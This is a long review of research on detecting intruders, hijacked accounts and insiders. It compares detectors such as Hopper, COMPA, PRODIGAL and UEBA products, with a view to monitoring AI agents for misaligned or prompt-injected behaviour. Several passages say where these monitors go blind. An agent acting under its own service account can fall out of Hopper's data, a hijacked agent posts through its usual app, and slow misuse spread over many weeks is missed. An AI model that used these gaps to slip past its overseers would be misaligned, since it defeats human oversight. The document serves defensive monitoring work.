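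This cleaning would make AI agents harder to monitor. Hopper proposes a connection for removal if it occurs more than 24 times a day on average, appears on at least half of all days, and uses an account that belongs to no employee. A busy agent with its own service account could easily meet all three conditions. Its logins would then be removed from the data unless the security team noticed it on the list of proposed removals.

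Ho and colleagues used the first two months as history and tested Hopper on the next 13. Dropbox knew of no real intrusions in that time, so the researchers used one attack by the company's red team, staff who play the part of intruders, and simulated another 326 with software. The software started from 50 randomly chosen employees and gave the intruder one of three goals: to spread to as many machines as possible, to reach any machine the employee couldn't access, or to reach a high-value server. It also varied how carefully the intruder hid.

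Hopper caught 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5%, including the red team's. It raised 3,560 false alarms over the 13 months, just under nine a day. The researchers compared it with SAL, an earlier detector by Siadati and Memon that flags rare logins unless they fit a common pattern, such as engineers in New York using machines in San Francisco. SAL raised 27,927 false alarms to catch the same number of attacks, nearly eight times as many as Hopper. With about as many false alarms as Hopper, it caught 156 attacks.

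Hopper caught 75 of the 82 simulated attacks that used only connections legitimate users had made before. A detector that flags new connections would miss all 82. In one attack, the intruder went from an employee's laptop to a server she had used on four of the previous 60 days, then used an administrator's stored credentials to log in to a second machine. The administrator had reached that machine from the same server on three of those 60 days. SAL would have had to raise over 14,000 alarms to catch this attack. Hopper caught it because the administrator had not logged in to the server in the previous 24 hours, so he couldn't have made the login from there to the second machine.

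Hopper missed 18 attacks. Nine involved a machine whose owner or type was wrong in the company's records. The other nine followed connections that the legitimate user had made on at least three earlier days, and Hopper would have caught them with a budget of 11 alarms a day instead of five. Of the 2,216 false alarms on paths with a clear change of credentials, 41.5% came from administrators setting up laptops at a remote office that the cleaning rules didn't cover.

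There are good reasons to expect worse results elsewhere. The researchers wrote both Hopper and the simulated attacks, and most of the simulated intruders had the goals that Hopper was designed to detect. The real records contained one attack, which was staged, and Hopper raised 3,560 false alarms on them. All the data came from a single company, which tries to give employees only the access they need. Ho and colleagues point out that where many employees have broad access, an intruder may never have to change credentials, and Hopper would then miss the attack. An AI agent with broad permissions would create the same problem.

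They also describe how a patient intruder could get past Hopper even at Dropbox. Malicious software on a shared server could wait until 24 hours had passed since the intruder's last login. As soon as an administrator logged in to that server, the software could use his credentials to log in to another machine. Hopper would attribute the new login to the administrator and ignore it.

### Accounts with steady habits and accounts without

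Office logins are fairly regular because people use the same few machines for their work. Social networks are a harder test because people post what they like when they like. *COMPA* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2013) describes a detector that profiles each account from its past posts. The profile has seven features: the hour of posting, the app, the language, the topic, the websites the account links to, the people it addresses, and whether those people are in the same local network. The detector only profiles accounts with at least ten posts.

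COMPA scores each feature of a new post from 0 to 1. Suppose a user has written 12 posts in English and nine in German. For language, another English post scores 0, because the user has written in English at least as often as the average of 10.5 posts per language. A German post scores a little under 0.6, which is one minus German's share of past posts (9 out of 21). A Russian post scores 1. COMPA then multiplies each feature's score by a weight and adds up the results. Egele and colleagues learned the weights from posts they had labelled by hand.

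| Feature | Weight on Twitter | Weight on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| App used to post | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| People addressed | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| Websites linked to | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| Hour of day | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Language | 0.58 | no effect |
| Topic | 0.39 | not used |
| Recipients in the same network | not used | 0.08 |

Whom an account addressed was the second most useful sign on Twitter but counted for very little on Facebook. Topic had the lowest weight on Twitter, though this was a weak test because COMPA recognised topics only by hashtags. The app used to post was the best sign on both networks. Thieves usually post through their own software, and the network attaches the app's name to the post, so the name is hard to fake.

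A change of app would help little in detecting prompt injection. An attacker who plants instructions in a document acts through the agent's usual software on its usual machine, whereas a thief with a stolen password uses different software. Detection would have to rely mostly on contacts and content, which on Facebook provided much less evidence than the app did.

COMPA's profiles raised too many false alarms to be used on ordinary accounts one at a time. Egele and colleagues checked 64,368 randomly chosen tweets against the profiles of the accounts that sent them, and 4% deviated enough to raise an alarm. They set aside those sent by well-known apps, read the remaining 2,191 and found no sign of an attack. People had tried a new app or taken up a new subject. The researchers were collecting about 15 million tweets a day, so a 4% rate would have meant some 600,000 false alarms daily.

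Their solution was to look for many accounts changing in the same way at the same time. Criminals who steal ordinary accounts usually want to reach many people, so they send similar messages from all of them. COMPA first grouped posts from the same hour that shared four consecutive words or a link. It then checked how many posts in each group departed from their authors' habits. The share needed for an alarm was

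th(n) = max(0.1, 0.82 − 0.005n)

where n is the number of posts in the group. A group of ten needed 77% and a group of 100 needed 32%. From 144 posts upwards, 10% was enough, because such a large group of similar posts is already unusual. COMPA also made an exception for popular apps, such as running trackers, that post standard messages on behalf of their users.

Egele and colleagues ran COMPA on 1.4 billion tweets from the summer of 2011 and 106 million Facebook posts from 2007 to 2009. When it grouped tweets by text, COMPA flagged 343,229 Twitter accounts, and the researchers judged 3.6% of these to be mistakes. After they removed six popular apps that caused many false alarms, it flagged 11,499 Facebook accounts, also with 3.6% mistakes. The researchers call these figures false positives, but the percentages are shares of the flagged accounts, so precision was about 96%.

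A later check supports the Twitter result. Three months after the experiment, 76% of the posts that COMPA had flagged as coming from stolen accounts were gone, compared with 18% of a sample from groups it had classified as harmless. Twitter or the account owners had evidently removed many of the flagged posts. Nearly all the accounts still existed, so most were probably hijacked real accounts rather than fakes.

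Because of this grouping, COMPA can't catch a single malicious post from one ordinary account. An extended version, *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015), applies COMPA to single posts, but only from companies and news organisations, which the researchers expected to have steadier habits. They checked the latest 100 posts from each of 78 such accounts. COMPA would have flagged no posts from 28 of the accounts and only one or two from each of another 20, but it would have flagged 47 of the 100 from The Guardian. The researchers suspect that several people with different habits ran that account. An AI agent that serves several departments could be just as hard to profile.

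COMPA could detect the hijacking of a steady account from a single post. In April 2013, hijackers used the Associated Press account to report an explosion at the White House, and the US stock market briefly fell by about 1%. The hour and language of the post were normal, but the hijackers had posted through Twitter's website instead of the agency's usual app and had left out the link that the agency nearly always included. COMPA also detected hijacked posts from Fox News, Skype and Yahoo News. These four detections are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers set the alarm threshold so that COMPA would catch all four.

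A faked attack was a more independent test. In July 2013, the restaurant chain Chipotle posted 12 strange messages and let people think its account had been hacked. News sites believed it, but Chipotle admitted three days later that it had staged the hack. COMPA had raised no alarm, because the only difference it found from the account's habits was that the messages addressed no one. It may have been right only because the posts came through the company's usual app. An agent hijacked by prompt injection would also post through its usual app, so COMPA might miss a real attack of that kind.

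### Unusual groups of recipients

Email offers a more direct test of whether a change in contacts reveals a hijacker. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) examines phishing in which a thief uses an employee's hijacked account to send colleagues and others a link to a fake login page. The study used 113 million emails from 92 organisations, all customers of the security company Barracuda Networks.

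To measure how unusual the recipients of an email are, they used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of people two groups have in common divided by the number of people in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an employee writes to five people, and the most similar email of the past month went to four of them and one other person. The two emails went to six people in total, and four of those received both, so the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. A thief who writes to 200 names from the address book will probably score much lower. The comparison covers every email that anyone in the organisation sent in the past month, so a group of recipients looks normal if a colleague has recently emailed it, even if the sender never has.

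The detector combines this number with the total number of recipients, the popularity of the websites the email links to, and whether the email contains phrases common in phishing. Ho and colleagues trained it on known attacks, so it had learned the patterns of phishing as well as those of normal email. In the trained detector, the popularity of the linked websites had a weight of 0.42 out of 1, the number of recipients 0.34, and the unusualness of the group 0.17.

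The detector was trained on emails from April to June 2018 and tested on 87 million emails from July to October. It found 96 of 110 known attacks (87.3%), including 49 that employees had not reported. It also raised 316 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in four was correct (23.3% precision). But the alarms were spread over four months and 92 organisations, and 44 of the organisations had no false alarms.

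Detectors that relied on behaviour alone had done far worse. Ho and colleagues cite one that used the sender's position in a social network and wrongly flagged 20% to 40% of cases. Another, which modelled each employee's timing, writing style and email metadata, had a false positive rate of 1% to 10%. Timing would probably have added little, since over 80% of the attacks in the new data took place during the account owner's normal working hours.

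The 87.3% detection rate is probably too high. The researchers could count only attacks that someone had reported or that one of their own methods had found, and these tend to be large mailings. In the training data, 95% of the hijacked accounts had sent phishing emails to at least 25 people. A thief who wrote one careful email to the head of accounting might have gone undetected and uncounted. The detector also ignores attachments and fake payment requests that contain no link.

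### What each detector leaves out

All the successful systems combined rarity with a second kind of evidence. *Thwarting Sophisticated Enterprise Attacks* (Ho, 2020), the thesis that contains the phishing work and an early version of Hopper, calls this specification-based anomaly detection. The designer writes down what an attack must involve, and the detector looks for anomalies that fit the description. Ho argues that ordinary machine learning struggles here because a company may suffer only one serious attack in several months or even years, while its employees do harmless but unusual things every day.

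The second kind of evidence reduces false alarms by narrowing what counts as an attack, but each system misses attacks that lack the evidence it requires. Hopper requires a change of credentials, COMPA requires similar posts from many ordinary accounts, the phishing detector requires a suspicious link, and Latte requires a program that someone started remotely.

It is less clear what the description should contain for an AI agent. If an attacker plants the same instruction in a supplier's invoice template, the invoice agents of many companies may start writing to the same new address within a day. A service that monitors all of them could group the messages as COMPA does. An attack on a single agent would produce no such group. The agent would also act under its own credentials, so Hopper's first condition might never apply. The exception is if the agent persuaded another agent with more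 access to act for it. Hopper's method of tracing a chain of contacts back to whoever started it could then be very useful.

A misaligned agent's behavior is harder to describe in advance than a thief's. Thieves want data, money or more accounts, and security staff know the steps they usually take to get them. An agent pursuing an unintended aim may not need any of those steps.

### Results on public data did not hold up

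Hopper, Latte and the phishing detector used private records, so outsiders can't easily check their results. Most other research on lateral movement relies on two public datasets. One contains 58 days of records from about 16,000 machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory, including a staged intrusion. The other, OpTC, comes from a simulated company network with 1,000 workstations, built for the US defence research agency DARPA.

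In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026), of France's national cybersecurity agency, found that many researchers using these data had made the test easier without good reason. Some kept only logins that used NTLM, an authentication method that all the labelled attack logins used, and so discarded a lot of harmless traffic that a real detector would have to handle. Others removed a random selection of uncompromised users, which a company could do only if it already knew which users were compromised. *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025) had similarly criticized an evaluation that used only NTLM logins from the first 14 days.

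Larroche then retested three widely cited detectors on all remote logins after the first 41 hours of the Los Alamos data. The table includes average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds from the strictest to one loose enough to catch every attack.

| Detector | AUC, original | AUC, retest | Average precision, original | Average precision, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
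| Pikachu | 0.94 | 0.78 | not reported | 0.00% |
| Euler | 0.99 | 0.98 | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| Argus | 1.00 | 0.98 | 32.27% | 0.09% |

Euler and Argus still rank a random attack above a random harmless login 98% of the time. But the retest data contain only 702 malicious logins among nearly 370 million, so even a small share of harmless logins ranked too high will far outnumber the attacks. An average precision of 0.09% is several hundred times better than random guessing but still far too low for a security team to use.

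On OpTC, the main problem was the labels. Earlier studies had treated all traffic from a compromised machine as malicious, which gave them more than 20,000 malicious examples. Larroche checked the attackers' own report and the system logs and found 1,359 malicious connections, only 249 of them related to lateral movement. On those 249, the three detectors had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.53, close to random guessing. Argus had originally reported 0.997. The detectors did better on all malicious activity taken together, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.86, because an attacker who scans the network produces a lot of conspicuous traffic. OpTC is a difficult test because it lacks system logs for half the workstations and all the servers, so part of the graph is missing.

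These figures may somewhat understate how likely a company is to notice an intrusion. Larroche points out that catching a few of an intruder's logins can be enough, because an investigator can then find the rest. He still concludes that the published results were "excessively optimistic" and that the problem remains open. Two earlier replication studies had reported similar problems: errors in published code, poorly documented tuning, and weak results on new data.

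Larroche did not rerun Bowman and colleagues' detector, but his survey raises doubts about its results too. Bowman and colleagues removed computer accounts from the test data. They also used 40 days of attack-free training data, much of which must have come from after the attacks, since all the labelled attacks took place in the first 30 of the 58 days. Nearly all the labelled attack logins at Los Alamos came from one machine in a single staged intrusion, so even a perfect score on these data would show only that a detector could catch that one intruder.

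## How well has it worked against insiders?

An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. Insiders resemble misaligned AI agents more closely than intruders do, because no outsider steers them and they often need nothing beyond their usual contacts. A clerk who pays a friend through false invoices opens the same supplier database and ledger as on any other day. She has no reason to switch to someone else's credentials, so Hopper would probably never flag her.

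*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) explains why insiders are harder to find than most anomalies. Insiders know the company's systems and procedures, their misconduct is a small part of what they do, and each step of it may be legitimate in another context. An engineer who copies 300 design files to a removable drive may be stealing them or preparing to visit a factory without a network connection. To find out, an investigator might have to check project assignments and work locations, which the computer logs don't contain.

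Young, Memory and colleagues (2014) point out in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that insiders also have to keep doing their jobs, because neglected work would attract attention. Their ordinary work then hides the misconduct. An insider who starts with small violations can even make them part of the baseline.

In the tests below, misconduct begins partway through an otherwise ordinary record. The results therefore apply better to an agent whose behaviour changes than to one that has misbehaved from the start.

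### Unusual combinations of email recipients

*Behavior Profiling of Email* (Stolfo, Hershkop and colleagues, 2003) describes an early attempt at Columbia University to detect misuse by looking at whom people email. The software searches a company's email for cliques, groups in which every member exchanges email with every other. An analyst sets how many emails two people must exchange to count as linked. The researchers suggest that cliques could reveal breaches of company rules. For example, lawyers may send each other patent applications all day, but it would be odd for the marketing department to receive one.

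The software can also find cliques in one person's sent mail. Suppose an employee has sent two emails to Ann, Ben and Carla, one to Ann and Ben, and one to Ann, Ben and David. The software drops repeated lists and any list that a longer one contains. That leaves Ann, Ben and Carla as one clique and Ann, Ben and David as another. A new email to Carla and David fits neither clique. A detector that scored each edge separately would treat both contacts as familiar, because the employee has written to each of them before.

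Stolfo, Li and colleagues, in *Detecting Viral Propagations Using Email Behavior Profiles*, tested this on the email of 15 volunteers. They used the first 80% of each person's sent mail as the baseline and added simulated virus emails to the rest, with recipients chosen at random from the address book. The clique check alone caught few emails with a single recipient, but the detection rate rose steeply with two or three recipients and approached 100% for longer lists. Combining it with two measures of how often and how widely a person writes caught 99% of outgoing virus emails, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. When the virus sent only one email every five days, the detection rate fell to 60%.

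The volunteers' own habits turned out to be unstable. For eight of them, the researchers compared each recipient's share of the mail in one period with that recipient's share in the next. They ran a statistical test on 7,947 such pairs of periods. If people kept to fixed habits, about 5% of the tests should have reported a significant change, but 60% did. The researchers concluded that this test could not reliably detect abnormal email, and measured the size of each change with the Hellinger distance instead:

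H = Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is recipient i's share of the earlier emails and qᵢ is their share of the later ones. If an employee first splits her mail equally between Ann and Ben, and then equally between Ann and Carla, H is 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The detector compares H with how much her mail usually shifts. For a consultant who changes clients every month, an H of 1 may be normal.

The volunteers' mail included no examples of insiders. An insider would be harder to catch than a virus that picks addresses at random, because an employee knows which colleagues normally receive the same mail. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that even a virus might escape detection by replying to everyone on an existing email. A hijacked AI agent could do that too. The researchers also warn that an account that constantly writes to new groups would cause too many false alarms, which could be a problem for an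 agent that handles customer enquiries.

### Simulated companies with simulated thieves

Testing a detector on insiders requires records that include them, which companies are reluctant to share. Many researchers therefore use synthetic data from the CERT Division, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. The group generated several releases with the company ExactData, under DARPA sponsorship (CERT Division, *Insider Threat Test Dataset*, 2020).

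*Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the generator, which simulates the logs of a large organisation's workstations over 500 days. It first builds a graph of relationships from departments, support roles and friendships, then assigns each simulated employee computers, files, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction. These factors affect one another. For example, losing a colleague to layoffs lowers an employee's satisfaction, and low satisfaction makes the employee less punctual.

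The designers then add a few insiders, following scenarios they developed with counter-intelligence experts. In one, the company lays off a group of employees, and an angry colleague who kept their job uploads company documents to Dropbox to profit from them. In the logs, the laid-off employees disappear from the staff directory, the remaining colleague's login times become irregular, and then the uploads appear.

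Each dataset contains only a few such incidents. The designers wrote every scenario by hand, so few of the threats were distinct. A detector may therefore be tested on incidents that are almost the same as those it was trained on.

Having so few insiders also makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 employees, five of them insiders. If a detector ranks all five first, its AUC is 1. If it ranks four of them first but the fifth 500th, its AUC drops to 0.9. An AUC of 0.98 may also be less impressive than it sounds, since a detector can reach it by ranking 20 honest employees above all five insiders.

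The simulated company's data are also much cleaner than the real logs used in the same research programme, as Glasser and Lindauer later found. They had no comparable real data when they built the simulation, so they largely guessed how often employees do ordinary things. Researchers can use such data to test whether a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use removable drives most, but not whether those employees are more likely to be thieves.

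This matters particularly for contact baselines. The simulated friendship network had three statistical properties typical of real social networks, but the email network, which also reflected reporting lines and project teams, did not. It isn't clear that a real office network would have these properties either. Still, real emails may be harder to model, even for a detector that does well on the simulated ones. The email text was also artificial. The generator at first drew words from Wikipedia articles on each employee's topics, and later drew whole sentences. That may be enough for a simple test of whether a message is off-topic, but not for more sophisticated analysis of its content.

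Researchers have since turned to language models for more varied data. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Gelman, Hastings and Kenley had Claude Sonnet 3.7 write system logs in which 1% of the data represented insider threats. The same model and GPT-4o then searched the logs for those threats. Sonnet 3.7 was searching for threats it had written itself, which might be easier than finding threats from real employees. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) describes Chimera, another research tool for generating insider data, as a possible way to narrow the gap between laboratory tests and real behaviour.

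### Planted thieves among 5,500 real employees

A DARPA programme, Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), provided a more realistic test. It used records of about 5,500 employees at a real company that DARPA did not name. Monitoring software on their workstations logged about 1,000 actions per person per day, covering file operations, emails, instant messages, logins, printing and web use.

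A separate team led by CERT simulated the insiders. It wrote scenarios based on real cases, chose employees whose ordinary work suited each role, and added invented actions to their real logs. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, by Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, describes this work. The groups building detectors received the answers only after they submitted their results.

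The planted actions affected about 0.2% of the employees and 0.08% of the user-days, where a user-day is one employee's activity on one day. That is much rarer than the 1% in Gelman and colleagues' logs. If a detector caught every bad case and had a false positive rate of 1%, about 50% of its alerts would be correct if 1% of cases were bad, but only 7% would be if 0.08% were.

Senator and colleagues built PRODIGAL, a system for ADAMS. It calculated more than 100 features of each employee's activity, such as the number of attachments sent, the number of different workstations used, and the share of file operations that involved a removable drive. It also built graphs of who emailed whom and who shared printers, computers and websites.

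The September 2012 test data contained 13 planted culprits, who were active on 98 user-days. In the main plot, three employees used email and instant messages to plan the theft of company secrets and start a rival firm. The table shows how many of those user-days each of five PRODIGAL detectors placed near the top of its list.

| Detector | AUC | In first 100 | In first 500 | In first 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
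| RPAD, compared with the employee's other days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| RPAD, compared with all employees that day | 0.863 | 4 | 20 | 57 |
| Unusual file activity | 0.881 | 1 | 17 | 54 |
| "Ambitious leader" scenario | 0.806 | 12 | 43 | 48 |
| Unusual web activity | 0.477 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

RPAD (relational pseudo-anomaly detection) learns which values normally occur together. It creates artificial user-days by drawing each feature separately from the real data, then trains a classifier to tell real days from artificial ones. Suppose an invoice agent makes 200 supplier lookups and 190 payments on a busy day, and 100 lookups and 95 payments on a quiet one. An artificial day might combine 200 lookups with 95 payments. If a real day looks like that, perhaps because someone is copying supplier records, the classifier will probably label it artificial and give the agent a high anomaly score.

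The version of RPAD that compared employees with their own past had the highest AUC in the table, but it would have been of little use to an investigator who could read only 500 user-days a month, because only three of its top 500 were planted. An investigator who read 5,000 would have found 72 planted days, with a precision of 1.4% and a false positive rate between 3% and 4%. Comparing each employee with everyone else on the same day gave a lower AUC but put 20 planted days in the top 500.

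The "ambitious leader" detector, which used the interaction graph, did far better among its top-ranked user-days. Its designers had imagined an employee who recruits colleagues to steal parts of a secret. For each employee with enough file activity, it added up that person's unusual behaviour and that of the people they exchanged instant messages with. It also counted suspicious phrases in the messages. In its top 500 user-days, it found 43 that the red team had planted, a precision of 8.6% and a false positive rate of roughly 0.3%. Its AUC was low because it ignored 33 planted days that didn't fit its assumptions.

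The designers didn't know the planted plot beforehand, but it resembled the one they had imagined, so the test favoured their detector. It was unfavourable to the web detector, which did no better than chance because the planted thieves did little on the web. A different plot might have reversed the ranking.

Signs that were weak on their own helped detection a great deal. When Senator and colleagues removed the 29 features that varied least, RPAD's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. An operator who monitors only the few measurements that look most informative might miss combinations that would reveal misconduct.

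### How high did the culprits rank?

Some detectors scored a whole month of each employee's activity, which gives a clearer idea of how many people a company would have to investigate. The best of these, RIDE, repeatedly divides the employees into two random halves and trains a classifier to tell the halves apart. Because the split is random, the classifier can succeed only by memorising individuals, and unusual people are easier to memorise.

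The October 2012 data contained six planted culprits. RIDE ranked them 30th, 90th, 100th, 138th, 166th and 228th among the 5,500 employees, with an AUC of 0.98. An investigator working down the list would have cleared 29 honest people before reaching the first culprit and 222 before reaching the last. The September results were worse. RIDE placed none of that month's 13 culprits in the first 50 and ten in the first 500.

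As with network intruders, one good lead may be enough. The October culprits belonged to two groups of three, and Senator and colleagues expected an investigator who found one member to identify the others from their interactions.

Young and colleagues followed PRODIGAL for eight months, during which the red team used 13 scenarios. The October plots accounted for only about 0.5% to 0.6% of each culprit's activity that month. Even so, the best daily detector ranked a day from one plot 13th and a day from the other 17th out of roughly 150,000. The conspirators exchanged few messages, but a surge in file activity over five consecutive days exposed them.

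A plot in April 2013 was closer to a test of contacts. The red team added 52 emails, 53 instant messages and 133 records of program use to two employees' logs, and described all of it as communication between the two. One of their user-days ranked first in the company that month. This is encouraging, but it was a single case, and the ranking may have depended partly on the program records.

The best detector changed from month to month, and its AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. A company wouldn't know which detector to trust, because it wouldn't already know who the insiders were. Young and colleagues therefore combined several detectors automatically, without using that information. The combination's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.90. It was within 5% of the best detector in six of the eight months and about 9% below it in the other two.

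The combination also had a higher AUC than the detectors designed for particular plots. That doesn't necessarily make it more useful, because a detector's AUC is lowered by every day of insider activity it misses. The "ambitious leader" detector had a poor AUC in September, but a short list of its top results would have given investigators the most leads.

Goldberg, Young and colleagues extended the experiment to 16 months in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017) and again reported results within 5% of the best detectors. By then they were preparing the system for operational users.

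Insiders were probably easier to find in the ADAMS tests than in real life in one respect. The red team added misconduct to a normal workload, which made the culprits busier, whereas a real thief might do less of their usual work and keep the total steady. Each plot also had to fit within a month. CERT found that two thirds of known insider cases had developed in less than a month, so the tests did not represent the other third. Nor did they represent an AI agent that misuses its access a little every week for a year.

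### How UEBA products score employees

Companies can buy detectors of this kind, which are sold as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). The software scores accounts and machines by comparing their behaviour with their own past and with their peers. The products start with many separate baselines for each account. *A User and Entity Behavior Analytics System Explained* (Lin, 2016) describes the product sold by Exabeam, where Lin was chief data scientist. Exabeam's product groups a user's actions into sessions, from login to logout, and checks them against more than 100 statistical indicators, including which machines the user logs in to and how much data they copy to a USB drive.

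Separate indicators can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Exabeam's *User Behavior Anomaly Detection Meets Distributed Computing* explains one solution. The software represents each day as a list of event counts, then uses singular value decomposition, a method that reduces many counts to a few common patterns. A day that these patterns explain poorly is suspicious. Shashanka, Shen and Wang (2016), in *User and entity behavior analytics for enterprise security*, used the same method and the Mahalanobis distance to find unusual behaviour among users of a server. The Mahalanobis distance is

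D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the day's list of counts, μ is the average list, and Σ records how much the counts vary and how closely they rise and fall together. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Suppose an invoice agent averages 200 lookups and 190 payments a day, each with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.9 between them. A day with 220 lookups and 210 payments has a distance of 2.1, because both counts rise together. A day with 220 lookups and 170 payments has a distance of 8.9, even though each count is again only two standard deviations from its average.

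The next step is to compare the employee with a peer group. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) suggests this formula for a measurement m:

z = (m − median) / (1.4826 × MAD + ε)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, or how far a typical member of the group is from the group's median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the median employee in a department uses 12 applications and the MAD is 2, a colleague who uses 40 scores 9.4, even if she has used 40 every month since she joined.

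The choice of peers can cause false alarms. Hawryluk and colleagues warn that people with the same job title may do different work. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes a more flexible method, which ranks up to 20 peers for each user by shared security groups, mailing lists and other factors. Smaller groups get more weight, so sharing a five-person project list counts for more than sharing the all-staff list. The software compares an activity with the user's history, the peers and the whole organisation, and scores it from 0 to 10.

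Finally, the products turn anomalies into risk points and add them up. In Exabeam's system, security experts set the points for each kind of anomaly, and analysts see the sessions with the highest totals. For example, a first login from a new country might add 20 points, a first visit to a server 10, and an unusually large copy to a USB drive 30. A session with all three would total 60 points, though none of the events would be alarming alone.

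Microsoft's *Tutorial* describes a score that adds up an employee's risky activities and alerts over the past seven days. Such a score tends to be high for people who do many slightly unusual things in a short time. Microsoft advises investigators to consider whether a high-scoring user is an engineer whose job often involves unusual activity. If an insider took one suspicious step every eight days, the score would never include more than one of those steps at a time.

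The software shows a user's position in red if it is at or above the organisation's 90th percentile. In a company of 5,000, as many as 500 people could be shown in red even if nobody had done anything wrong. The red number is therefore useful for deciding whom to look at first, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to be a malicious insider.

### How accurate are the products?

There is little independent public evidence on this. The Microsoft and Exabeam descriptions explain how the scores work but give no detection rates or false positive rates. Lin concedes that a system based on anomalies without expert knowledge would produce too many false positives to be practical. He says Exabeam's combination of anomalies and expert knowledge works well for customers, but he is describing his employer's product and gives no figures.

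Another vendor, Gurucul, does advertise a figure in *We Invented UEBA*, "70% fewer false positives". That could mean a drop from 10,000 false alarms a month to 3,000, or from 100 to 30, and only the second would be easy to manage. The figure also doesn't measure how many insiders the software misses.

Harrell, Master and Dietz (2023), however, argue in *Adaptive Detection and Policy Transformation for Insider Threats* that modern organisations lack an effective way to detect insiders. They blame analytic tools that don't connect technical warning signs to an organisation's own policies. This is a general judgement rather than a measurement of any product.

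The ADAMS results are the closest substitute for an independent product test, because a separate team planted the culprits and didn't reveal who they were. But PRODIGAL was a research prototype with access to detailed records from every workstation. A commercial product that receives only login and cloud records would have less data, and its expert-assigned points might make up for some of that or none of it.

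## How many alarms are false, and why?

Most of the detectors described so far raised more false alarms than correct ones, often at false positive rates of 1% or less. The main reason is that nearly everything they examine is harmless.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Let π be the prevalence, which is the share of cases that are bad. Let D be the detection rate, the share of bad cases that the detector flags, and let F be the false positive rate. Out of N cases, the detector flags NπD bad ones and N(1 − π)F harmless ones. Dividing the flagged bad cases by all flagged cases gives the precision. N cancels out, which leaves a form of Bayes' theorem:

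precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a company runs 2,000 AI agents and scores each one every hour, which makes 48,000 hourly windows a day, and suppose one of those windows is bad. If the detector catches 95% of bad windows and has a false positive rate of 1%, it will raise about 480 false alarms a day and, on average, 0.95 correct ones, so about 0.2% of its alarms will be right. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking a day's alarms will take about 40 hours.

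A higher detection rate would hardly help. Even if the detector caught every bad window, its precision would only rise from 0.20% to 0.21%. A lower false positive rate makes a much bigger difference:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 480 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 48 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 4.8 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 0.96 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate must fall to about 2 in 100,000. Each agent would then cause a false alarm less than once every five years, compared with about once every four days at a rate of 1%.

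The share of windows that are bad matters just as much. If there were one bad window a month instead of one a day, only about one alarm in 15,000 would be correct at a false positive rate of 1%. In a test with equal numbers of bad and harmless windows, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Experiments with many planted attacks can therefore make a detector look far more precise than it would be in use.

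Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer networks. He imagined an office with a couple of dozen users, whose machines wrote a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day that affected ten records each. Two of the day's 100,000 groups of ten records were therefore bad. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be right. Axelsson expected that people would stop caring about the alarms at that rate.

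He had to guess how common intrusions were and how many false alarms a person would tolerate. He based the second guess on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. The anomaly detectors for which he found published results had false positive rates at least ten times too high.

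Axelsson acknowledged that his calculation suits quick attacks better than stolen accounts, which may leave traces for longer. Rogue agents may also leave traces for longer. If the bad agent in the example misbehaved for six hours instead of one, about 1.2% of that day's alarms would be right, which is six times the share for one hour but still far below half.

### Why a high AUC can be misleading

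Even a detector with an AUC as high as 0.95 could be useless to this company. On average, 5% of the harmless windows would score higher than the bad window, so someone who read the day's windows from the highest score down would have to read about 2,400 harmless ones before reaching the bad one.

AUC is also a poor guide to the top of the ranking, as the PRODIGAL results showed. A detector that ranks the bad window first on 19 days out of 20 and last on the other day has the same AUC as one that ranks it about 2,400th every day.

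A more informative measure is how many bad windows the detector catches at a fixed number of false alarms a day. The table shows this for a detector with an AUC of 0.95, assuming the scores of harmless and bad windows follow bell curves of equal width.

| False alarms a day | False positive rate | Bad windows caught |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.002% | 4% |

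The number of alarms a day also affects whether anyone will read them. If a team can check 50 alarms a day but receives 480, about 90% will go unread. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, uses the share of alarms that nobody decides on as one measure of alert fatigue, and lists the rarity of real attacks among the main causes of that fatigue.

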